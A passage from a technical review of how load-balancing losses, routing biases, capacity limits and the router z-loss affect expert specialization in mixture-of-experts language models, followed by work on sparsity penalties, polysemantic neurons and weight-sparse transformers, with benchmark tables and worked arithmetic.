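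With up to 128 experts, no combination of loss strength and offset was clearly best. With more experts, the offset made predictions worse, and the imbalance with the offset grew drastically as the number of experts increased. The paper is inconsistent about which combination was worst. According to the main text, it was the weak loss without an offset, but according to a figure caption, it was the strong loss with one. Either way, the balancing settings affected prediction much less than the number and size of the experts did.

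The suggested cause of the growing imbalance is that a step of 0.001 is too large. The arithmetic supports this if the router adds the offset to softmax probabilities, which average 1/N for N experts. The average is about 0.016 with 64 experts and 0.002 with 512, so with 512 experts a single step equals half the average probability and can redirect many tokens at once.

Hou and Yurtsever found a similar trend in smaller layers, in models that trained first on books and then on code. After the switch, MaxVio was:

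| Experts per layer | Balancing loss | Bias, sign rule | Bias, error-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Imbalance grew under every method, but fastest under the sign rule. The error-based rule had an advantage, because Hou and Yurtsever tuned its strength for each number of experts and left the sign rule's step at 0.001. But a step of 0.0001 gave almost the same results with 64 experts, so coarse steps may explain the problem only in much larger layers. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) also reports that the sign rule failed to keep the load even in a brain-imaging model. Its revised rule scales each update to the size of the error, keeps the average offset at zero and caps large offsets.

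MaxVio also does not show whether the same expert is always the busiest, which matters for roles. Hou and Yurtsever compared the MaxVio of single steps with the MaxVio of the load added up over 2,000 steps. The two are equal if one expert is always the busiest. With the balancing loss, the 2,000-step value was more than 65% of the single-step value in every layer. With either kind of bias, it was below 25% in all but two layers, so the overload moved from expert to expert. A bias therefore stops any expert from keeping a larger share of the tokens for long, even if its role requires one. This comparison used only one run per method.

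### A loss with a steeper penalty

Weak balancing is not inherent in methods that work through the gradient. Chen and colleagues changed the standard loss in two ways to create φ-balancing. They replaced the count fᵢ with a running average mᵢ of the expert's probability, and they applied a logarithm to it:

loss = N·Σ (ln mᵢ + 1)·Pᵢ, summing over all N experts

With averages of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the coefficient in φ-balancing is 0.64 for expert 1 and −1.30 for the others, a gap of 1.95. The standard loss would give a gap of 0.6. With averages of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the gap would be 4.57 for φ-balancing and 0.96 for the standard loss. The standard gap can never exceed 1, but the logarithmic gap grows without limit as an expert's average approaches zero, so φ-balancing pushes routing most strongly toward neglected experts.

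The running average is supposed to represent the whole corpus instead of one batch, but the best results came when the newest batch had a weight of 0.6 to 0.7, which means that the last two batches made up 84% to 91% of the average. The logarithm seems to matter more than the running average. A version with the running average but no logarithm had a MaxVio of 0.61 and a validation loss of 3.098, compared with 0.10 and 3.084 for the version with both.

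Chen and colleagues compared φ-balancing with the standard loss and with a bias in models with 16 experts and 986 million active parameters. The scores below are for MMLU and for C-Eval, a test of general knowledge in Chinese:

| Method | MMLU, batch size 32 | MMLU, batch size 512 | C-Eval, batch size 32 | C-Eval, batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 41.96 | 42.74 | 42.58 | 43.87 |
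| Routing bias | 41.58 | 42.46 | 42.87 | 44.00 |
| φ-balancing | 42.88 | 43.18 | 43.96 | 44.36 |

The standard loss scored higher than the bias on MMLU and lower on C-Eval, with both differences under half a point. φ-balancing scored highest throughout, but its lead over the standard loss on MMLU fell from 0.92 points to 0.44 as the batch grew. This drop fits the earlier evidence that much of the harm from a balancing loss comes from a narrow scope.

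In the two layers that Chen and colleagues plotted, experts had sharper preferences for particular domains under φ-balancing than under the standard loss. A balancing gradient is therefore compatible with clearer domain specialization. But the loads in these layers were mildly uneven, which allows stronger preferences, and the plots don't include a model with a routing bias. The fine-tuning tests also compared φ-balancing only with the standard loss. Average scores were 2.0 to 2.7 points higher with φ-balancing across three models.

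### Routing information on mixed and single-domain text

Hou and Yurtsever provide the most informative comparison of domain specialization, which they measured by routing mutual information. They continued training the released OLMoE model with different balancing methods. One set of models trained for 16,500 steps on a mixture of six kinds of text, such as web pages, mathematics and scientific papers, and then for another 16,500 steps on code alone. Another set skipped the mixture and trained only on code. Each stage covered about 540 million tokens.

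The test covered all seven domains. The starting model scored 0.141, out of a maximum of 1.95. Each cell below gives MaxVio first and routing mutual information second. MaxVio refers to the text on which the model had just trained:

| Method | After mixed text | After mixed text, then code | After code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.91 / 0.146 | 5.71 / 0.143 | 5.79 / 0.137 |
| Balancing loss, coefficient 0.01 | 0.88 / 0.135 | 4.42 / 0.114 | 4.29 / 0.110 |
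| Bias, sign rule | 0.34 / 0.145 | 0.51 / 0.077 | 0.46 / 0.074 |
| The same models, bias removed | 0.87 / 0.147 | 4.61 / 0.125 | 4.14 / 0.110 |
| Bias, error-based rule | 0.07 / 0.145 | 0.11 / 0.077 | 0.11 / 0.074 |

On mixed text, the routing bias made the load much more even and left the router's information almost unchanged. The balancing loss barely improved the balance, yet it reduced the router's information by about 8% relative to training without balancing. This difference may be partly because the loss penalised uneven load within each batch, which held only eight sequences. The bias moves by 0.001 per batch, so it responds mainly to imbalance that lasts for many batches, over which all six kinds of text appear.

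On code alone, the ranking reversed, and the model with the loss kept more information (0.110) than the models with a bias (0.074). This was largely because the weak loss did less balancing, leaving the load nearly as uneven as no balancing at all. OLMoE sends much of its code to a few experts, so the use of those experts is a sign that the text is code. Evening out the load on pure code requires spreading the code over all 64 experts, which removes that sign.

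To compare the methods fairly, at similarly balanced loads, Hou and Yurtsever also trained models with balancing-loss coefficients of 0.08 and 0.4. Each increase made the load more even but reduced the information. At 0.4, the load was still less even than with a bias, and the router retained less information. So the bias preserves more domain specialization for a given degree of balance, but a weak loss preserves more if uneven load is acceptable. The paper's statement that the bias-based methods have better balance and more information than the others is true in comparison with the strong loss but not the weak one.

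About half of the bias's effect came from spreading the code across the experts. The rest came from the six older domains, because the same offsets made them use the experts more similarly. Offsets fitted to one kind of text can therefore make routing less distinct for text that no longer appears in training.

### The cost in prediction

The benchmark results follow the same pattern. These are the figures for models that went straight to code:

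| Method | MaxVio during training | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on the earlier mixture | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 2.40 | 5.46 | 55% |
| No balancing | 5.83 | 2.19 | 7.23 | 50% |
| Loss, coefficient 0.01 | 4.43 | 2.19 | 7.21 | 49% |
| Loss, coefficient 0.4 | 0.95 | 2.25 | 7.60 | 46% |
| Bias, sign rule | 1.01 | 2.19 | 7.36 | 46% |

All the models got better at code and worse at the text they had been trained on before. The model with the routing bias worsened more on that earlier text than the model with the weak balancing loss. With a coefficient of 0.4, however, the loss balanced the load across experts about as well as the bias did, but perplexity was worse than with the bias on both kinds of text.

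The extra forgetting grew with longer training. After five times as many steps, perplexity on the earlier mixture was 8.18 with the bias and 7.53 with the weak loss, though most of that gap had appeared after twice as many steps. Hou and Yurtsever suggest that the offsets send code to experts that specialise in other subjects, and that training on this code overwrites what those experts had learned. If so, a bias can erase experts' roles without changing the router's weights.

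Models trained from scratch predicted about equally well with either method. With 64 experts and six runs per setting, average perplexity was 0.01 to 0.03 higher with the sign-rule bias than with the balancing loss, and the standard deviation between runs was also 0.01 to 0.03.

### Removing the bias after training

An offset is stored separately from the router's weights, so researchers can set it to zero and see how the router assigns tokens without it. Hou and Yurtsever did this with their trained models. In the model that went straight to code, routing mutual information rose from 0.074 to 0.110, and the load became uneven again. Perplexity fell from 2.19 to 2.17 on code and from 7.36 to 7.17 on the earlier mixture, so the experts still worked better with the tokens that the router assigned them without the offset.

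This makes it possible to divide the lost information into a part that disappears with the offset and a part that training has built into the weights. The losses below are relative to the model without balancing:

| Training | Method | Information lost | Recovered by removing the offset | Left in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | Loss, 0.01 | 0.027 | – | 0.027 |
| Code only | Bias, sign rule | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
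| Mixed text, then code | Loss, 0.01 | 0.029 | – | 0.029 |
| Mixed text, then code | Bias, sign rule | 0.066 | 0.048 | 0.018 |

All of the damage from the balancing loss is in the weights. More than half of the damage from the routing bias arises when experts are selected, but the rest is also in the weights, because the bias changes which tokens each expert learns from, and the router and later layers then adapt to those experts. In the models that went straight to code, the bias did as much lasting damage as the weak loss.

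A routing bias has an advantage over a balancing loss for interpreting a model, because its effect on routing is partly visible. Comparing the routing with and without the bias shows which assignments come from the router's scores alone and which ones balancing has imposed. A balancing loss can't be switched off in a trained model to make the same comparison. But users get the model with its bias on, so labels for its experts should describe that version.

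Most of these differences come from one training run per setting. Hou and Yurtsever resampled the test passages and found that the 95% interval for each information score was narrower than 0.006, but these intervals reflect only the choice of passages, not the randomness of training. The drop from about 0.14 to 0.074 is large and appears with both kinds of bias and both training sequences, so it is probably not due to chance. The gap between 0.135 and 0.145 on mixed text could more easily be due to chance.

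The same applies to Ahrac and colleagues' two models. Their router vectors differed greatly in all three layers examined, but their losses on held-out web text differed by only 0.007. *Slicing and Dicing* reports a standard deviation of 0.01 in the loss on the same kind of text across five random seeds of a much smaller model.

Training with more seeds would show whether such gaps are real, but not what causes them. To separate the effects of the balancing loss and the z-loss, researchers would have to train models with each one alone. The routing-information test began with a model that already had a balancing loss, so it shows how balancing alters existing roles, not how roles first form.

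## Capacity limits and stability terms

Balancing losses and routing offsets make the router less likely to choose an overloaded expert, but neither puts an upper bound on the expert's load in any one batch. A capacity limit does. Fedus and colleagues needed one because their software required every array to have a fixed size. They set it as

capacity = capacity factor · (tokens in the batch / number of experts)

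With 1,000 tokens, 10 experts and one expert per token, each expert's equal share is 100 tokens, and a capacity factor of 1.25 raises the limit to 125. If the router chooses one expert for 300 tokens, that expert processes 125 of them and drops the other 175. When each token uses k experts, the equal share and the limit are both k times as large.

### When an expert is full

The simplest solution is to drop the 175 excess tokens. They skip the expert, which then learns from 125 tokens instead of 300. What it learns depends on which tokens it keeps. Fedus and colleagues fill the places in the order in which tokens appear in the batch, which should leave the mixture of text roughly the same. Keeping the tokens with the highest router scores would narrow the mixture, because the expert would lose the tokens that suit it least.

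Engineers can also send the excess tokens to experts with spare capacity. Suppose the 300 tokens are code, and another expert has 75 free places after receiving the 50 law tokens the router chose it for. If code fills those places, it makes up 60% of that expert's training data, even though the router chose the expert only for law.

Fedus and colleagues expected rerouting to help, but found no benefit. They suspected that performance suffers when a token goes to an expert other than the one the network has learned to associate with it. In domain-specific training of models with more than 250 billion parameters, *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) found that rerouting did worse than dropping, even though it preserved more computation and used only experts that were similar enough to the token. The paper suggests that rerouted tokens change the mixture on which an expert specializes, and that even a similar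 enough token can produce a gradient incompatible with the expert's existing role. However, the comparison measured model quality, so it doesn't directly show that the experts' roles changed.

Capacity limits also have a scope, and engineers often apply them to small groups of tokens. Suppose a layer has four experts and receives equal amounts of code and prose overall. Experts 1 and 2 split the code evenly, and experts 3 and 4 split the prose. In a group that contains only code, experts 1 and 2 each receive half the tokens, but a capacity factor of 1.25 limits each expert to 31.25%, so the layer drops 37.5% of the group. If the group contained equal amounts of code and prose, each expert would receive 25% and the layer would drop nothing. A capacity limit with a narrow scope therefore interferes with domain specialization much as a narrow balancing loss does.

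Capacity limits usually have little effect on prediction quality. When Fedus and colleagues lowered the capacity factor from 2.0 to 1.0, the loss after 100,000 steps rose from 1.554 to 1.561, and training ran 16% faster. In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) raised the factor from 1.0 to 1.25 and lowered the loss by 0.011, about an eighth of the reduction they got from tripling the size of a dense model. In fine-tuning, dropping 10.6% of tokens instead of 0.3% lowered their score on a language-understanding benchmark by only 0.2 points. *Slicing and Dicing* found that dropping no tokens gave a small but consistent gain, which faded at 1,024 experts.

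These results concern prediction and benchmark scores. Few training experiments from 2025 or 2026 vary a capacity limit and also measure what the experts do. The closest experiment changes whether tokens select experts or experts select tokens.

### Experts that pick their tokens

In token-choice routing, the usual method, tokens pick their experts. In expert-choice routing, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, the ones with the highest scores for that expert. With 1,000 tokens and 10 experts that take 100 each, the load is even without a balancing loss.

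However, under expert choice, some tokens may get several experts and others none. If ten experts each took 100 of 1,000 tokens and all ranked the same 100 highest, the other 900 would go unprocessed. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, found a milder form of this in image models. With 100 to 1,000 experts, the share of unprocessed tokens could exceed 40–50% in some layers, because most experts picked the same tokens. Token choice with an equally tight limit left up to about 25% without an expert. Expert choice still produced better models. When token choice drops a token, a place in another expert stays empty, whereas in expert choice another token gets the computation.

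Experts that pick the same tokens may be redundant, but they could also perform different operations on those tokens. Experts with no tokens in common may still learn similar functions, as *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) points out.

Expert-choice routing is hard to use in ordinary language models because each expert's selection depends on the scores of later tokens, which don't exist yet during generation. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, where this is less of an obstacle because they refine many positions of a text together.

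*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* solves the problem by giving each expert a cutoff. The expert processes every token that scores above it. The cutoff is a running average of the score that would have admitted the right number of tokens in past batches, so the load is even on average but can vary within a batch. The experiments compare this method with expert choice over pools of different sizes, in models with 16 routed experts, of which a token uses one on average:

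| Routing method | Tokens in the pool | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token choice, three balancing settings | – | 2.892–2.898 |
| Expert choice | 2,000 | 2.910 |
| Expert choice | 8,000 | 2.845 |
| Expert choice | 64,000 | 2.841 |
| Expert choice | 512,000 | 2.843 |
| Cutoff | running average | 2.844 |

The models trained with expert choice used cutoffs when tested, so part of the penalty for the smallest pool comes from this switch. Training loss was also highest with that pool, but by a smaller margin.

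The cutoff method gave experts preferences for code or mathematics about as sharp as those from the largest pool, so experts could specialize by domain without strict equality within each batch. Prediction stopped improving once the pool reached about 64,000 tokens, but the preferences kept sharpening up to 512,000, so sharper preferences do not always lower the loss. The smallest pool also made experts more likely to pick the same tokens. The first token of a text was selected about ten times on average, compared with about twice under the cutoff method.

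### Skipping experts that are rarely used

He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, tested how much rarely used experts matter by skipping them in trained models. They wanted to speed up inference, where loads can be very uneven even if the model was trained with a balancing loss. In OLMoE, the busiest expert sometimes received more than seven times the average load, close to the maximum of eight times.

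They compared two ways of reducing the work. One skipped the least-loaded experts in each forward pass: one of the eight in Mixtral, and 10% of the experts in the other models. The other imposed a capacity limit and dropped the excess tokens with the lowest router scores. In OLMoE, skipping experts removed only about 2% of token assignments, while the capacity limit removed 12%. A third method kept the limit but let tokens also use experts with free places on the same device. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks:

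| Model | Unchanged | Least-loaded experts skipped | Excess tokens dropped | Free places also used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-Instruct | 63.5 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-Chat | 65.9 | 64.4 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | 69.3 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 68.9 |
| Mixtral-8×7B-Instruct | 74.3 | 72.2 | 73.8 | 74.5 |

Skipping experts did more harm than the capacity limit in every model, and in OLMoE it did so despite removing a sixth as many assignments. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the capacity limit removed the assignments with the lowest router scores, while skipping an expert removed all of its assignments, including those with high scores. Dropping excess tokens at random reduces this problem. In another version of OLMoE, doing so at the same capacity factor lowered performance on eight of the benchmarks by 2.7 points, while skipping experts lowered OLMoE-Instruct's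 performance on the same eight by 2.9 points. If the limit removed a similar share of assignments in both versions, removing an assignment to a rarely used expert still did several times as much harm as removing a random one to a busy expert.

A low load is therefore poor evidence that an expert is useless. The expert may do work that few tokens need but that other experts can't do, like the Maltese expert in the layer with one expert per language. But the test doesn't identify what the skipped experts did. They were also selected anew in each pass, so an expert with a low load on one text could have had a high load on another.

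Sending tokens to experts with spare capacity helped at inference, although rerouting during training did not. One reason may be that the weights are fixed at inference, so an unsuitable token can't change what an expert has learned. The method also lets some tokens use more experts than usual, which may account for part of the gain.

A looser limit can still speed up the model. Since a device waits only for other devices, He and colleagues tried capping the total load of each device instead of each expert. A Qwen3 model scored 75.6 with no limit. The device limit made it 1.31 times as fast and lowered its score to 74.8, while the expert limit made it 1.23 times as fast and lowered its score to 73.9.

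### The router z-loss

The z-loss limits the size of the router's scores rather than the number of tokens. For each token, it is

z-loss = (ln Σ exp(zᵢ))², summing over all N experts

and training uses the average over all tokens. Zoph and colleagues introduced it because computers store large numbers less precisely. Suppose ten experts have a score of 128 and an eleventh has 128.5. The softmax should give the eleventh a probability of 0.142. The number format bfloat16, common in training, can round 128.5 to 128, which makes all the probabilities 0.091. Near a score of 2, the rounding error is at most about 0.016, so the same difference of 0.5 would survive.

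They chose a coefficient of 0.001. All three of their runs with the z-loss were stable, compared with four of six without it. This is weak evidence by itself, because three runs would all be stable about 30% of the time even if the z-loss did nothing. *OLMoE* (2024) later reported fewer spikes and a lower loss with the same coefficient, though the z-loss slowed training by about 2%.

The z-loss can also affect the router's preferences among experts. For a token with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, the sum of the exponentials is 11.6, its logarithm is 2.45, and the z-loss is 6.0. The gradient for each score is 2·2.45·pᵢ, where pᵢ is that expert's softmax probability, which gives 3.13, 1.15, 0.47 and 0.16. Training lowers the highest score most, so the gaps shrink and the router's preference weakens, even though subtracting 2.45 from every score would bring the loss to zero without changing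 any probability.

The z-loss doesn't depend on load. Swapping the scores of two experts leaves it unchanged, so a router that sends every token to expert 1 can have the same z-loss as one that divides the tokens evenly. In an undated web report, Li, Jin and colleagues argue that engineers often mistake the z-loss for a balancing tool. They trained models with about 50 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 1 billion. With a large coefficient, the z-loss made the experts in the last layer collapse, but it helped the early layers.

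They attribute the contrast to two opposite problems. With the AdamW optimizer, a few experts tend to dominate in later layers. In early layers, the hidden states differ too little for the router to separate them well, so the experts may not become distinct. A single coefficient for the whole model can therefore help where experts are too alike but do harm where a few already dominate.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, argue that even before training starts, a random router spreads tokens widely if their hidden states are diverse and collapses if they are not. When hidden states are too similar, a balancing method can even out the load, but it can't create the differences between tokens that experts need to take on separate roles.

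### Even load without a distinct function

In the early layers that Li and colleagues describe, tokens can be spread evenly across experts, with MaxVio near zero, while several experts respond to similar tokens. Their outputs may also be weak compared with the shared expert's. These layers resemble the invented layer in which tokens went to experts at random.

To detect the problem, Li and colleagues measure the gap between the router's highest score and the lowest score among the selected experts. In their models, each token uses 8 of 512 experts. If the gap is small, the router gives the selected experts similar scores, and experts just below the cutoff might work as well.

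They also apply the MaxVio formula to the sum of an expert's router weights instead of its token count. Suppose half of 100 tokens use experts 1 and 3, and the other half use experts 2 and 4. Each expert receives 50 tokens, so the usual MaxVio is zero. If experts 1 and 2 always have a weight of 0.9 and their partners 0.1, the summed weights are 45, 45, 5 and 5, and the new measure is 0.8. It detects experts that receive tokens but contribute little. It would be zero for four identical experts with equal weights, so finding redundancy still requires removing experts.

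In removal tests, other training choices can also affect how replaceable experts are. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, removing an expert did less damage in models trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. Repeating the training data had the opposite effect. In models with 80 million active parameters, 32 passes over the data instead of one increased the damage by a factor of 1.1 with 16 experts and 2.3 with 128. Experts that are harder to replace are not necessarily better, since the paper also finds that MoE models overfit more to repeated data. The experts may have become harder to replace partly because they had memorized different text.

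Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the most striking case of balanced but useless experts in a self-published web report from August. They trained models with 60 and 180 billion parameters. In each MoE layer, every token used a shared expert and eight of 768 routed experts, and a routing bias balanced the load. In the lower MoE layers, the routed experts' weights first grew, then shrank to less than a tenth of their initial size. Training and validation losses fell normally, and the load measures eventually looked healthy. Yet switching off every routed expert in an affected layer barely changed the model's quality.

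Jin and colleagues chose an unusually sparse, narrow and deep design to make the failure easier to see, so it may be milder in ordinary models. But they also report collapsed layers in three released models, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. Both web reports are the developers' own accounts of their experiments.

The optimizer explains why the weights shrank. AdamW divides the average gradient by its typical size plus a small constant, epsilon, which prevents division by zero:

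update ≈ average gradient / (typical gradient size + epsilon)

With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ and the usual epsilon of 10⁻⁸, the update is about 0.99. If the gradient falls to 10⁻⁹, epsilon dominates and the update is only 0.09. Weight decay, a regularizer that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, does not weaken as the gradient falls. The gradients in the lower layers were so small that decay outpaced learning. Weight decay, itself an auxiliary constraint, was thus acting on experts that the prediction loss had almost stopped training.

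Lowering epsilon to 10⁻¹² restores the update to almost 1 in this example. In the experiments, both this change and switching to Muon, an optimizer that rescales whole matrices instead of single weights, kept the experts' weights from collapsing. But scores on downstream tasks did not improve accordingly, so experts whose weights had not collapsed could still be of little use. Muon may also make the load less even, since Hernanz found that it makes the first MoE layer harder to balance.

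Jin and colleagues trace the deeper problem to the first few thousand steps of training. If later layers learn to do without the lower experts then, those experts receive hardly any gradient afterwards and rarely recover. To prevent this, they temporarily made the first MoE layer predict the next token itself, a task that later layers could not do for it. In the 180-billion-parameter model, they applied this extra loss for only 4,000 of 135,000 steps. The experts did not collapse, the load became more even, and the MMLU score rose by 2.8 points. Once later layers relied on the lower experts, the ordinary prediction loss was enough to keep those experts useful.

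## Sparsity penalties on neurons, weights and dictionary features

Balancing losses and capacity limits affect which tokens each expert learns from. Sparsity penalties work at a smaller scale, by keeping most of a network's activations or weights at zero. They sometimes narrow each neuron's role, because a neuron that is usually inactive can respond to few inputs. But they can also combine two unrelated functions in one neuron, or leave a unit inactive in some cases that its apparent role should cover. The outcome depends on what the penalty applies to and on which concepts occur together in the data.

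### How one neuron ends up with two features

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that neurons can become polysemantic by chance, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. The paper calls this incidental polysemanticity, to distinguish it from superposition, where neurons are polysemantic because there are too few of them. One cause is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the activations and so favours having few nonzero activations.

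Their model is a small autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. It has n features and at least as many hidden neurons, m. Each training input contains exactly one feature. Feature i has a list of weights Wᵢ, one for each neuron, which the network uses both to encode the feature and to decode it. The loss is

loss = Σᵢ [(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ max(0, Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ·Σₖ |Wᵢₖ|]

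where j runs over the other features and k over the neurons. The first term is zero when the network reproduces the feature at full strength. The second penalises output for features that are absent. The third is the L1 penalty, with strength λ.

Ignoring the second term and constant factors, a positive weight w changes at the rate

(1 − |Wᵢ|²)·w − λ

Suppose a feature has weights of 0.9 and 0.3 on two neurons, and λ is 0.05. The squared weights add up to 0.9, so the first factor is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The larger weight then changes at a rate of 0.1·0.9 − 0.05 = 0.04, and the smaller one at 0.1·0.3 − 0.05 = −0.02. The penalty subtracts the same amount from both rates, but the growth term is proportional to the weight, so the smaller weight shrinks to zero and only the first neuron represents the feature.

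At first, which neuron comes to represent a feature is nearly independent of the other features. If one neuron happens to start with the largest weight for both dogs and aeroplanes, it can come to represent both. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature then triggers the other's output, and the second term of the loss removes one of them from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, dogs push the neuron to +1 and aeroplanes push it to −1. The output layer turns negative values into zero, so the network reproduces both features perfectly and nothing in the loss separates them.

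With n features and m neurons, two features share a strongest neuron with probability 1/m, and about half of the pairs that do have opposite signs. There are roughly n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of such opposite-sign pairs is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, this gives 64 pairs with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096. Simulations over this range followed the formula. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 neurons, 64 times as many as there are features.

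The L1 penalty in this model gives features their own neurons, but it also makes it possible for two features to end up on the same neuron by chance. Without the penalty, training would not favour a single neuron over a combination of many, and every neuron would respond a little to every feature.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that features never occur together. If a picture showed both a dog and an aeroplane, the signals of +1 and −1 would cancel and the network would reproduce neither, so training would tend to separate the two features. Most unrelated concepts rarely occur together, but the model doesn't show how rare this must be for the result to hold. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, accepts that the mechanism exists in simplified settings and reports that Lecomte and colleagues also observed it in trained models. It concludes that finding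 neurons that respond to several things does not show that a network lacks capacity, because unlucky starting weights can produce such neurons even when the network has neurons to spare.

### When an energy cost separates factors

The dog and aeroplane neuron works only because its activity can go below zero. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) studies neurons whose activity is never negative, like the firing rates of neurons in a brain. It proves that, under certain conditions, such neurons use the least energy to carry information when each responds to a single factor, meaning a property that varies independently of the others, such as an object's colour or position.

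Suppose two factors, e₁ and e₂, each vary uniformly between −1 and 1. One neuron could carry e₁ and another e₂, and each would need a baseline of 1 to stay non-negative. Alternatively, the two neurons could carry the mixtures (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2, which contain the same information. Each mixture can fall to −1.41 when both factors are at their extremes, so each neuron needs a baseline of 1.41. Energy is the average squared activity, which equals the variance plus the square of the baseline. The total energy is 2·(1/3 + 1) = 2.67 for separate neurons and 2·(1/3 + 2) = 4.67 for mixed ones.

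In general, the minimum energy for a fixed total variance C is

energy = (1 + a²/σ²)·C + a²·(sum of |Mⱼₖ|·|Mⱼₗ| over all neurons j and all pairs of different factors k and l)

Here, a is the largest value a factor can take, σ² is its variance, and Mⱼₖ is the weight of factor k in neuron j. The second term is zero only if no neuron has more than one non-zero weight.

An ordinary sparsity penalty does not have this effect. If the neurons may be negative and need no baseline, the average L1 penalty in the same example is 1.00 for separate neurons and 0.94 for mixed ones, so it slightly favours mixing. The reverse holds if the data contain one feature at a time, each with a value of 1:

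| Neurons | Energy of non-negative neurons, both factors vary | L1 penalty, both factors vary | L1 penalty, one feature at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor each | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 4.67 | 0.94 | 1.41 |

Whittington and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. With six independent factors, an L1 penalty on activity did not produce single-factor neurons at any strength they tried, but it did with six categories, only one of which was present at a time. The result for categories need not contradict Lecomte and colleagues, whose features also occur one at a time. Whittington and colleagues used ten neurons for six categories, and for those numbers the formula for shared neurons, counting the 15 pairs exactly, predicts an average of only 0.75 shared neurons per run.

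The theorem identifies the optimal arrangement but does not show whether training will find it, whereas the chance collisions arise during training. Still, the theorem suggests a remedy for those collisions. If the shared neuron's activation had to be non-negative, dogs and aeroplanes would both have to increase it, each would trigger the other's output, and minimising the loss would separate them.

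### What the energy theorem requires

The first version of the energy theorem for networks that see only a mixture of the factors contained an error, which Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted. In their correction, Whittington and colleagues add the condition that each neuron's activity must be a linear function of the factors, and they give a counterexample to show that the theorem fails without it. Four neurons carry the positive and negative parts of the two mixtures from the example above. One is active when e₁ + e₂ is positive and another when it is negative, and the other two do the same for e₁ − e₂. None needs a baseline, because each is silent half the time. All four respond to both factors, yet their total energy is 0.67, half that of the best linear code with the same read-out weights.

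Four neurons that carry the positive and negative parts of e₁ and e₂ themselves would also have an energy penalty of 0.67. So in this example, the penalty is the same for clear and mixed roles once neurons can be non-linear. The evidence that it separates factors in non-linear networks comes from experiments. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on non-linearly distorted inputs. The later layers developed single-factor neurons, but the early ones stayed mixed.

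The original theorem also required independent factors. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replace this with an exact condition for linear autoencoders. What matters most is whether the factors can reach their extremes together. In a simple case with uncorrelated factors, mixing saves energy if

b² < b₁² + b₂²

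where b is the baseline that a mixed neuron needs, and b₁ and b₂ are the baselines of the two neurons that could replace it.

If temperature and daylight each range from −1 to 1 and the data include a cold, dark day, a neuron that adds the two needs a baseline of 2 to keep its activity from going negative. Its squared baseline is 4, while those of two separate neurons total 2, so separate neurons incur a smaller penalty. If the lowest sum in the data is −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1.2, which squares to 1.44, and mixing incurs the smaller penalty. A neuron can also subtract one factor from the other, so cold, bright days matter as well. Data with all four extreme combinations produce separate neurons even if some combinations are much more common than others. Dorrell and colleagues could switch the best solution from separate to mixed by deleting a single data point. In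 non-linear networks, removing extreme combinations made neurons mix the factors much more than adding correlations that left the range intact.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, extend these results to inputs that mix the factors in any linear way. If two factors affect the inputs similarly, the penalty on weights encourages the network to encode them similarly too. This can make the network merge factors it would otherwise separate, or occasionally the reverse. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study classifiers instead of autoencoders. They prove that non-negative neurons with an energy penalty each represent one underlying variable, provided there are exactly as many neurons as variables and the variables follow a particular sparse distribution. In their simulations, only networks with both sparse data and non-negative neurons reached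 this arrangement. They reached it slowly, but weight decay made the process considerably faster.

Language models only partly meet these conditions. Weight decay is common and penalizes large weights, but the neurons in current experts multiply two values together and can be negative. No one has a list of a language model's factors either, so their ranges can't be checked. The theorems explain why clear neurons are possible without a training objective that targets them, and they identify non-negativity as the condition that a plain sparsity penalty lacks.

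### Networks with very few connections

A network can also be sparse in its weights, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models this way at OpenAI. They reasoned that a neuron with few connections can't spread a concept over much of the network, and that its connections are easier for a person to trace.

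They used a strict limit instead of a penalty. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at each point. MoE models are sparse in a different way, because they use few of their weights for any one token but have very few weights equal to zero.

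The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how the string began. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or group of components, that could still do the task with a loss of 0.15. They replaced the activity of each component outside the circuit with its average over the training text, so that it carried no information about the task. They mainly measured the number of connections left in the circuit.

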